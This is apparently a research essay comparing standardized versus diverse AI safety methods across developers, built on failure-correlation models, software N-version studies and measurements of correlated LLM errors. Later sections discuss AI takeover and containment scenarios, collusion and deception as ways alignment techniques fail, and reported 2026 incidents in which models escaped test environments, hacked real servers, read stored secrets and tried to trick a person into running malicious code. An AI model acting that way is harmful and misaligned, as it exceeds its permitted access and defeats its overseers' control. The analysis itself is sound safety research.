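| 0 | 1 | 0.085 | 0.348 | 24.6% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 6.8% |
| 2 | 25 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 5% |
| 3 | 125 | 5.08 | 3.43 | 3.4% |

At s = 1 the average loss is the average number of failures, Np, so the choice with the lower failure probability is better. At a fixed failure probability, correlation lowers the average loss when s is below 1 and raises it when s is above 1. As s becomes very large, the average loss comes almost entirely from futures in which everyone fails, and the break-even value approaches 2.5%, the same as for the all-failure threshold.

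The running example ties exactly at s = 2. The square of the number of failures equals the number of failures plus twice the number of failing pairs, so the average loss is

Np + N(N − 1)[p² + ρp(1 − p)].

This gives 0.25 + 0.81 under standardization and 0.50 + 0.56 under the mix, about 1.06 in both cases. The formula depends only on p and ρ, so the tie holds for every pattern of clustering, not only the common-draw model.

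After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Beale, Rand and colleagues applied the same loss function to banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). In their model, each bank divides its money among several assets. Each asset's gain or loss is an independent draw from a Student's t distribution, in which extreme losses are much more common than under the bell curve. A bank fails if its total loss exceeds its capital, and society's loss from k failures is k^s, where s is at least 1.

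When s is 1, the expected cost is the sum of the banks' separate chances of failure. Each bank minimises its own chance by spreading its money evenly over all the assets, so the expected cost is lowest when every bank does that, even though they then hold identical portfolios and fail together. When s is higher, the extra cost of joint failures can outweigh the benefit each bank gets from spreading its money evenly.

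An example with two banks and two assets shows why. Each asset has a 7% chance of a moderate crash and a 3% chance of a severe one. A bank with all its money in one asset fails in either kind of crash, so its failure probability is 10%. A bank that holds half of each fails only if either asset crashes severely or both crash moderately, which has a probability of 6.4%.

If both banks hold half of each asset, they always fail together, and the expected cost is 0.064 × 2^s. If each bank holds a different asset, exactly one fails with probability 18% and both with probability 1%, for an expected cost of 0.18 + 0.01 × 2^s. Identical portfolios have the lower expected cost at s = 1 (0.128 versus 0.20), but separate ones do at s = 2 (0.22 versus 0.256). The expected costs are equal at an s of about 1.7.

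Banks in the paper's model can hold assets in any proportions, so they are not limited to these two extremes. As s rises, the best arrangement moves towards one where banks still diversify but favour different assets.

The dilemma in the title arises because no bank wants this. Each would be safer with the fully diversified portfolio, so the regulator would have to ask it to accept a higher risk of failure for the sake of the system. AI developers would be in the same position if losses escalated steeply. A developer in the running example's mix could halve its own failure probability by adopting the shared method. At s = 3, a regulator who wanted the mix would therefore have to stop companies from using the method they all believed was safer.

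### Layers inside one developer's system

Dung and Mai make the best-developed argument for diversity in AI safety, which concerns techniques that protect the same system. Their example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time showed how much the protection depends on whether the layers fail together. To find out how much real techniques might fail together, they asked which of seven general conditions could defeat each of seven techniques.

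In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the raters with an AI that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on the judgments of a less capable supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a task into parts for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system learns from the combined result.

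The seven conditions that could defeat them are:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, in money or in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in training, models start to pretend to share human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
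- **Spillover:** narrow training, for instance on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- **Checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalization:** a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalization |
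|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | yes | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

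"Yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique. These verdicts follow the paper's discussion of each technique, which differs in places from its summary table. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, and leaves open whether capability growth would defeat Scientist AI.

The cheap techniques share the most weaknesses. Every condition that could defeat RLHF could also defeat RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, so combining the three adds little protection against the dangers on this list. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalization, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two. They also see promise in Scientist AI, but doubt that private companies would accept the loss of performance, and suggest that publicly funded projects might.

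The paper stresses that these verdicts are tentative. A "yes" means only that a condition brings a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques with identical rows could still fail at different times. The table therefore doesn't show how correlated their failures are.

Dung and Mai are right that, for layers, less correlated techniques should be favoured over more reliable ones. Suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. Technique C fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing technique also fails. Technique D fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing technique. Both layers fail 5% of the time if C is added as the second layer, but only 2% of the time if D is added, even though D fails four times as often as C.

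Although D is the better layer, it is the worse choice for a second company when either company could cause a catastrophe alone. If the first company uses the existing technique, the chance that at least one company fails is 10% when the second uses C and 28% when it uses D.

The two kinds of diversity are compatible, however. Suppose that two techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, and that every failure comes from a flaw in the technique. If three companies use one and two use the other, U is 19%. If all five companies use both as layers, U is 1%. If each company instead used its own pair of independent techniques, U would be 4.9%. A common standard that requires several dissimilar layers combines the benefits of diversity inside each company and correlation between companies. This works only if the techniques can be combined, and Dung and Mai warn that some, including Scientist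 AI, may not fit with current training methods.

Researchers can also study many techniques while developers use few. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some in reserve, in case a problem such as resistance to shutdown becomes serious under the methods in use.

### One good version or several

Software engineers have argued for decades about whether to put their effort into one very reliable program or several ordinary ones that vote. The choice involves a trade-off between the quality of each program and the correlation between their failures, because the voting system fails only when a majority of its programs fail.

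If three versions each fail on 1% of demands and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 0.03% of demands, so voting makes the system 34 times as reliable as one version. If their failure correlation ρ is 0.1 and the common-draw model applies, at least two fail together on about 0.13% of demands, and voting makes the system only eight times as reliable. In that model, voting can never improve reliability by more than a factor of 1/ρ, which is ten here, however reliable the versions are. A single version that is more reliable than the ordinary ones by a larger factor than that is better than voting among them.

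*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) examines Les Hatton's well-known 1997 case for the other side. Hatton accepted that separately written versions do not fail independently, but argued that three ordinary versions would still beat one state-of-the-art version, because voting improves reliability more than extra effort on a single version does. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as software became more reliable.

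Littlewood and colleagues tested that last expectation on two existing sets of results. The first was the Knight and Leveson experiment, which had 27 versions. Averaged over all the versions, a voting group of three was 19 times as reliable as a single version. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst versions one at a time. The advantage fell to a factor of 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to as much as 92 after fifteen. On the whole, this supported Hatton.

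The second set showed the opposite pattern. It came from an experiment in which other researchers had tested 20 versions on about 900,000 inputs each, in six conditions that included simulated sensor failures. Voting made the system only about twice as reliable in the condition where single versions were most reliable, but 64 and 12 times as reliable in the two conditions where they were least reliable.

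Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their early modelling suggested that dependence between versions could either rise or fall as the versions improved. They concluded that nobody could trust a general claim that diversity is the better investment without measuring the dependence and then predicting how it would change. In another report from the same year, *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) found that existing knowledge supported no strong general recommendations about such practices.

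According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha concluded in 2001 that a project with limited time and money should almost always spend them on one reliable program rather than split them between three that vote. The post adds that voting improves reliability, but even a small probability of shared faults removes much of the gain, so other kinds of protection are usually better value.

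Neither side in this debate had to consider a system in which each extra version adds another way to fail. AI developers face the same problem as software engineers only if it takes several failures to cause harm. They would then need measurements of the dependence between failures that software engineers lacked even with a million test cases.

### Whether one AI failure would be enough

Which rule applies to AI depends largely on whether well-behaved systems could restrain one that has escaped human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that one failure is enough, because a sufficiently capable unaligned system, meaning one that does not pursue the goals its developers intended, would kill everyone and leave no second try.

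In Yudkowsky's account, careful developers do not change this. About two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too, and a safe system in one company's data centre would not stop them. Only a "pivotal act" would do so, a single enormous step that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned system. Yudkowsky's deliberately exaggerated example is destroying all the specialised chips on which AI runs. Any system able to do this would be very dangerous if it were unaligned, so Yudkowsky sees no safe and modest way to stop the other developers.

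On this argument, N depends on whether anyone performs a pivotal act. If the first developer to reach the dangerous level succeeded in one, no other developer would have the chance to fail. The total risk would then be the first developer's own failure probability, and correlation would not matter. If no one performed such an act, each later developer would add another attempt, and standardization helps most in that case.

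In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disputes that one failure would quickly lead to doom. He expects capabilities to grow gradually, so that by the time an AI system could overpower humanity with some extraordinary new technology, slightly weaker systems would already have transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways. He also argues that aligned systems can reduce the danger without any single pivotal act, by speeding up safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned system would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

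Christiano does not think containment would be easy, and the same essay accepts that AI systems could take power in an abrupt coup that leaves people little chance to resist. The disagreement is over what the rest of the world would look like when a dangerous system appeared. Other developers' systems could protect people only if they were about as capable, were already in wide use, and had not failed in the same way. A shared safety method puts the last condition at risk. Evan Hubinger, also an AI safety researcher, has forecast that advanced AI systems will tend to be aligned or misaligned together. If they were misaligned together, few aligned systems would be left to contain the others.

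Research on emergency responses is not reassuring. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, considers three extreme ways to fight a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools built to fight it. Only the last resembles containment by other AI systems. Reporting on this work, Vox notes that today's models already run across several data centres, and that a rogue system could copy itself to more servers before people could switch it off. Stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

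Defenders would also have to know who or what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it.

A more hopeful possibility is to make the world hard to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would protect people whether the danger came from an unaligned system, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. If those defences did not rely on the developers' safety methods, they could work even if every developer failed.

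Nobody has to be certain about containment to compare standardization with a mix. Let h be the chance that containment fails when at least one developer has failed and at least one has not. Suppose that a catastrophe is certain if all five fail, because no healthy system is left. If A is the all-failure probability, then

risk of catastrophe = A + h(U − A).

In the running example, the risk is 4.0% + 4.5% × h under standardization and 2.0% + 32.8% × h under the mix. The two are equal when h is about 7%, so the mix is safer only if containment works more than 93% of the time, even when a single healthy developer has to hold off four failed ones. If containment works half the time, the risk is 6.3% under standardization and 18.4% under the mix.

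The same formula applies when someone is unsure how many failures are needed. If they assign probability h to one failure being enough and 1 − h to all five being needed, the break-even value of h is again 7%. If the alternative is that three failures are needed, it is 5%. Under the beta-binomial model, the 7% figure rises to 11%.

Much of this advantage comes from assuming that the shared method is twice as good. In the model where each method has a 5% chance of a flaw and each developer has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake, the shared method is no better than the others, and the five different methods have no common flaw. The break-even value of h is then 24%. Someone who expects containment to work nine times out of ten should choose standardization in the running example but five different methods in this model.

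## What is known about correlation and quality across AI developers

The choice between standardization and a mix depends on the failure correlation under each (ρ_s and ρ_m) and on the quality gap. Nobody has measured any of the three for catastrophic failures. On tests, AI models from different developers usually fail together more often than chance would predict. In the two studies whose measure is closest in form to ρ, the average correlation between models from different families is between 0.26 and 0.46.

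### Errors on tests and failures in the world

Researchers measure how far two models' errors coincide by giving both models the same questions and marking each answer right or wrong. The correlation across questions has the same formula as ρ, with each question replacing an imagined future. But only one future actually happens, and an irreversible catastrophe can occur at most once in it, so there is no list of outcomes from which to calculate ρ.

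The two correlations can differ in either direction. In the earlier example of an unknown failure rate, each developer fails with probability 1% if AI safety is easy and 41% if it is hard, which gives a correlation (ρ) of 0.30. If researchers could run every developer's system thousands of times, they would measure a correlation of zero, because they would be testing in only one of these two worlds, and failures are independent within each. Tests therefore don't measure the correlation that comes from not knowing how hard AI safety is.

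Conversely, two models might miss exactly the same questions, which would make their measured correlation 1. But ρ could still be close to zero if a catastrophe depended on something the questions don't cover, such as whether one company had left a monitor switched off.

Test results are still useful evidence about one source of ρ, the blind spots that different companies' systems share.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

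In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer among the questions that both got wrong.

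On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%. The chance level there was about 13%, because most questions have ten options.

If two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, their agreement rate is 60%, but the correlation between their errors need not be 0.6. Suppose each model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 40 questions and might give the same wrong answer on 24 of them. If they always err on the same questions, both are wrong on all 200 and might give the same wrong answer on 120. The agreement rate is 60% in both cases, but the correlation between their errors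 is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Catastrophic risk depends on whether developers fail in the same future, even if they fail in different ways.

The study found that, on Helm, having the same developer raised a pair of models' agreement rate by 2.2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by 5.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) used a measure that corrects for chance agreement and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If the same holds for safety failures, ρ_m will rise as AI improves, even without any standardization.

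Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the models' errors don't explain the whole gap. But the gap shows how far from independent a mix of models can be when the outcome depends on all of them.

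*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure for forecasting. Spiro asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the mean only to 0.78.

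This measure makes the models look more alike than they are, because both errors include the same outcome. If half the events happen, two forecasters who know nothing and choose their probabilities independently, around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have a correlation of 0.86 between their errors. Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so the models may well be unusually similar, but a fair comparison would need the same questions and the same measure. The 0.77 should not go into the formulas as ρ_m.

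Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, marked answers only as right or wrong, so the result is closer in form to ρ. Across 15 current models from nine providers, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairs from 15 openly available models accept the same false claims. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. Both studies compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families.

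| Measurement | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixture of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, another kind | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Choosing models from different families lowers the correlation in every row, but never by more than 0.1. Gorbett and colleagues also calculated how much this helps when one model checks another and an error gets through only if both make it. With the first kind of probe, choosing different families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation was lower. The models' error rates varied so much that they mattered more than family. Diversity should help most when harm requires both models to fail, but even then it did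 little unless the models were also accurate.

Separate runs of a single model suggest how high correlation can go. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between such runs, ranging from 0.59 to 0.83 across models. The correlation reached about 0.92 in Bhardwaj and colleagues' pairs of identical agents. Companies that adopt the same safety method share much less than copies of one model do, so the running example's ρ_s of 0.8 is high by comparison. But an undiscovered flaw in the method could raise ρ_s to that level without affecting the answers to ordinary test questions.

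*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between the two best, Claude and Gemini, compared with an average of 0.90 within a group of weaker models. With so few tasks, the true correlation between the best two could be as high as about 0.36. Still, this pattern is the reverse of what Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, so better systems may not always have more correlated errors.

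Chen also measured how often every model fails at once, which pairwise correlations can't determine. All 67 models in the pool failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The Gaussian copula predicted 2.1% when fitted with the latent correlation it requires. An earlier version of the analysis used the correlation between right-or-wrong outcomes instead, which lowered the prediction to 0.16% and made the ratio of observed to predicted failures more than ten times as large.

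The remaining excess suggests that every model fails on a few of the problems, much as every developer would fail if all their safety methods shared a flaw. A few errors in the answer key would produce the same excess, and 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

### Repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents (models equipped to write, run and correct code) the specification from Knight and Leveson's 1986 missile-interceptor experiment. They got 69 attempts from combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight attempts passed the same kind of entry test as in 1986, and the researchers ran each of these on a million random inputs.

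Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger.

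Using a different company's agent gave only limited protection. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different systems. Most of the other pairs from different systems had no positive correlation. An average correlation would hide this split. The pattern looks more like the model with hidden flaws than a moderate tendency to fail together, because two programs either contain the same mistake or have failures with little in common.

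Majority voting still helped, because it removed the failures that only one program had, though it left the shared ones. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group of three failed on more than 419.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with different tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. Voting among five solutions achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from one model.

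Two details matter for catastrophic risk. Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what the problem allows, and an AI catastrophe would probably also arise in unusual conditions. However, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones, which again conflicts with the multiple-choice results. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Two models can fail on the same input less often and still give the same wrong answer more often when both fail.

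Like the original experiment, both support a positive ρ_m but can't give its value.

### Whether AI systems will be aligned or misaligned together

Evan Hubinger forecast in 2020 that advanced AI systems will be aligned or misaligned together, mostly for economic reasons. Training a leading system costs far more than running it, so its developer will deploy many copies. Other organisations will usually find it cheaper to buy or license a copy than to train a rival. Those that compete will imitate what worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use one generation of AI to help build the next, which may pass on whatever alignment the first one has.

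One critic replied that systems can have similar algorithms and still differ in alignment, because companies fine-tune them on different data for different jobs. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, this later training only points it at a task and does not change whether it is really trying to do the task. The critic still expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, because people would work to align all of them. On that view, this work both raises correlation and lowers each developer's failure probability.

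The forecast has proved only partly right. Chen tested models from 21 providers, so buying a copy of a model has not replaced training a rival. But the providers do build their models in similar ways. Spiro suggests that models' errors are correlated because the models learn from much the same public internet, use closely related designs and go through similar training on human feedback.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) distinguishes several things two AI systems can share, including their training data, the models they descend from, their alignment training and the tools around them. Choosing a system from a different company changes the alignment training and perhaps some of the ancestor models, but usually leaves much of the training data the same. Two companies could therefore use different safety methods and still share a flaw that came from their data.

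Companies also exchange safety information directly. Felstead describes an agreement announced in March 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Few details of how it works are public. It could make common flaws rarer if members use it mainly to warn one another of dangers, but it moves the industry towards standardization if they use it to copy one another's methods.

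These measurements don show whether Hubinger or the critic is right. The small differences between same-family and cross-family pairs suggest that what companies do differently has a limited effect on factual errors. But models probably acquire many of those errors from shared data before fine-tuning. Whether a model pursues its developer's goals could depend much more on fine-tuning, and none of these studies tested whether it does.

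### Comparing the safety of different companies' systems

The evidence on the quality gap is thinner. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's models, but this was a pilot, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that by August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that both companies' agents took unauthorised actions. In one case, an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code. Using a single tester makes the comparison fairer than if each company ran its own tests, but this result doesn't establish which company's safety method is better.

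Even a clear ranking would not measure the quality gap, which compares the same developers' failure probability under two arrangements. A cross-company test compares developers that differ in model and staff as well as safety method. If company A's agents behaved better than company B's, B might gain nothing by adopting A's method, because A's advantage could come from more careful work or a model that is easier to control. A more useful experiment would apply two methods to the same model, then repeat the comparison with another company's model and staff.

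Estimating the probability of catastrophe from test results also requires knowing how misbehaviour in tests relates to catastrophe. Suppose agents misbehave in 4% of tests under one method and 2% under another. If each such act has the same small chance of leading to catastrophe, the quality gap is about 0.5. If catastrophe requires two independent lapses at the same moment, the gap is about 0.25. If the agents recognise tests and behave better in them, the results may be weak evidence about either probability. Experts can still have good reasons to prefer one method, but they can't yet derive figures such as p_s = 5% and p_m = 10% from published tests.

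### The 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

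Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found them when it reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Axios reports that Meta later said its models had also hacked real systems during testing, so at least three developers had such incidents. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (6 December 2026) reported that the European Union could open formal investigations of both companies that month.

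These incidents are stronger evidence of a high ρ if such incidents are rare. If each company had a 10% chance of one, the probability of both having one would be 1% if the incidents were independent and 8.2% if ρ were 0.8, so seeing both would be about eight times as likely under the higher correlation. If each had a 95% chance, the two probabilities would be 90% and 94%, and seeing both would be almost no evidence of a high ρ.

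Anthropic's figures suggest something closer to the second case. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected runs across the three incidents. If another company ran as many tests and also averaged three incidents over that number of runs, it would have at least one incident about 95% of the time, even if its incidents were independent of Anthropic's. This estimate is rough because three incidents don't establish a rate and other companies may run more or fewer tests. Lowenstein Sandler also cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

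Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement, and it encouraged other companies to do the same. Companies can therefore report failures around the same time even when the failures are independent.

The known causes differ too. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to contain them, while Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic blamed a configuration error that gave its models internet access. In the model that separates flaws from mistakes, a configuration error at one company counts as the developer's own mistake (e), but the models' readiness to attack real systems once they could reach them might be a flaw common to every method in use (c). If so, we can learn more from the incidents about c than about the effect of sharing a method.

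The evidence for correlation is stronger within one company than across companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes the Hugging Face attack as the work of hundreds of agents acting together, few of which refused to take part. Counting each agent as a separate attempt when estimating N would be a mistake.

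Incidents would be better evidence if every company reported near misses in the same way, along with the number of tests it had run and the cause of each failure. Felstead lists incident sharing as one way companies could collaborate. Researchers could use these records to estimate the share of near misses caused by a flaw in a method, which the beta-factor model uses to estimate correlation. However, the records would cover only failures that people stopped, and failures that nobody can stop may have different causes.

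### When the mix is already correlated

If different methods already tend to fail together, the choice between standardization and a mix matters less. The table uses the common-draw model and shows increasing levels of correlation within the mix, while keeping the running example's five developers, 10% failure probability for the mix and ρ_s of 0.8. The last two columns give the highest failure probability at which a shared method still matches the mix.

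| ρ_m | At least one fails in the mix | All fail in the mix | Break-even p_s if one failure is enough | Break-even p_s if all must fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34.8% | 2.0% | 24.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.6% | 4.0% | 19.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.6 | 22.4% | 6.0% | 14.4% | 7.5% |
| 0.8 | 16.2% | 8.0% | 10% | 10% |

As ρ_m rises, both break-even values move towards 10%, the mix's failure probability. Someone who believes that one failure is enough should then accept a smaller loss of quality to get a shared method, and someone who believes that all five developers must fail should require a smaller gain in quality to give up the mix. When the two correlations are equal, both should choose the method that fails less often.

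People who still want diversity would do better to choose methods by how they behave than by which company made them. Tieman and Markou compared how 38 models construct their answers to open-ended prompts, then used the differences to choose groups of five models for unrelated tests. Deciding by majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. This deliberate selection produced a modest gain, and a regulator would have far less data on how safety methods fail.

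In the running example, the shared method fails 5% of the time. If a catastrophe requires all five developers to fail, the shared method and the mix are equally risky when ρ_m is 0.4 under the common-draw model and about 0.56 under the beta-binomial model. Chen's cross-family correlation of 0.46 on the easier tests lies between these values, so which choice is safer would depend on the model even if that correlation carried over unchanged from test questions to catastrophes. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, standardization has the lower risk at every correlation in the table.

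## Choosing the wrong method and learning over repeated rounds

Experts who can't measure failure probabilities may recommend the wrong method. Suppose in the running example they expect the shared method to fail 5% of the time, but it fails 15%, with ρ still at 0.8. U is then 23.1% instead of 8.5%. Standardization is still safer than the mix, whose U is 34.8%, and stays safer until the shared method's failure probability reaches the break-even point of 24.6%.

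The experts could also allow for the chance that they are badly wrong. Suppose the shared method either fails 5% of the time, as they believe, or is certain to fail. Standardization is still safer if the chance of the second case is below about 29%. If the method would fail 40% of the time in the second case, instead of always, standardization is still safer when that chance is as high as 63%.

This tolerance disappears if a catastrophe requires all five developers to fail. With the 15% method, all five fail in 12.0% of futures, compared with 2.0% under the mix. The mix protects against a bad choice because one developer with a sound method is enough to prevent the catastrophe. If the shared method fails only 1% of the time, all five fail in 0.8% of futures, but an 11% chance that it really fails 15% of the time cancels its advantage over the mix. The same doubt could not change the choice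 if one failure were enough for a catastrophe, since even the 15% method beats the mix in that case.

### A better method after one round

So far the developers have chosen a safety method only once. In practice they will build one generation of AI systems after another, and people have to survive every generation, or round. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, also measure success across all rounds, by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each one. Each chance is conditional on no catastrophe having happened yet, so the rounds need not be independent.

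A mix could be worth its extra risk if it showed developers which method works best. Suppose after one round under the mix, developers discover a much better method and all adopt it, which cuts U to 2% in every later round. For U to be that low with a ρ of 0.8, the new method's failure probability must be about 1.1%, less than a quarter of the original shared method's. Under standardization, developers learn nothing, and U stays at 8.5%. The table gives the chance of surviving every round so far. In the last two columns, people can recover from half of the first-round failures, perhaps because the first systems are weaker.

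| Rounds | Standardization, every failure fatal | Mix, every failure fatal | Standardization, half of first-round failures survivable | Mix, half of first-round failures survivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 65.2% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 63.9% | 87.6% | 81.0% |
| 3 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| 6 | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 41.0% | 54.4% | 42.9% | 68.9% |

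If every failure is fatal, the mix needs six rounds to overtake, because it loses about a third of all futures in the first round. If half of the first-round failures are survivable, it needs four rounds.

In general, let v be the any-failure probability per round once the mix has found the better method, let f be the share of first-round failures that are fatal, and let U_s and U_m be the any-failure probabilities under standardization and the mix. After T rounds, the mix has the higher chance of survival if

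(1 − fU_m)(1 − v)^(T−1) > (1 − fU_s)(1 − U_s)^(T−1).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

T − 1 > ln[(1 − fU_s)/(1 − fU_m)] ÷ ln[(1 − v)/(1 − U_s)].

The first logarithm measures how much survival the mix loses in the first round, and the second measures how much it regains in each later round. With f = 1, they are 0.338 and 0.069. Their ratio is 4.9, so the mix needs five further rounds to catch up. If v is as high as U_s, the mix never catches up.

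The next table shows the first round in which the mix is ahead. In the last row, developers need two rounds to find the better method, and the survivable share applies to both.

| What developers learn from the mix | Every early failure fatal | Half survivable | Nine in ten survivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect method (v = 0) after one round | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| v = 2% after one round | 6 | 4 | 2 |
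| v = 5% after one round | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| v = 2% after two rounds | 12 | 7 | 3 |

Even a perfect method takes five rounds to make up for the extra risk taken to find it if early failures are fatal. If the mix has only a 50% chance of revealing the 2% method, and developers otherwise adopt the ordinary shared method after the first round, the mix overtakes the shared method at ten rounds instead of six.

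The mix does better if the shared method was a mistake. If that method actually fails 15% of the time and nobody notices, standardization carries a 23.1% risk in every round, and the mix is ahead after two rounds, with a 63.9% chance of survival against 59.1% for standardization. A wrong choice that seemed tolerable for one round does much more harm when developers repeat it.

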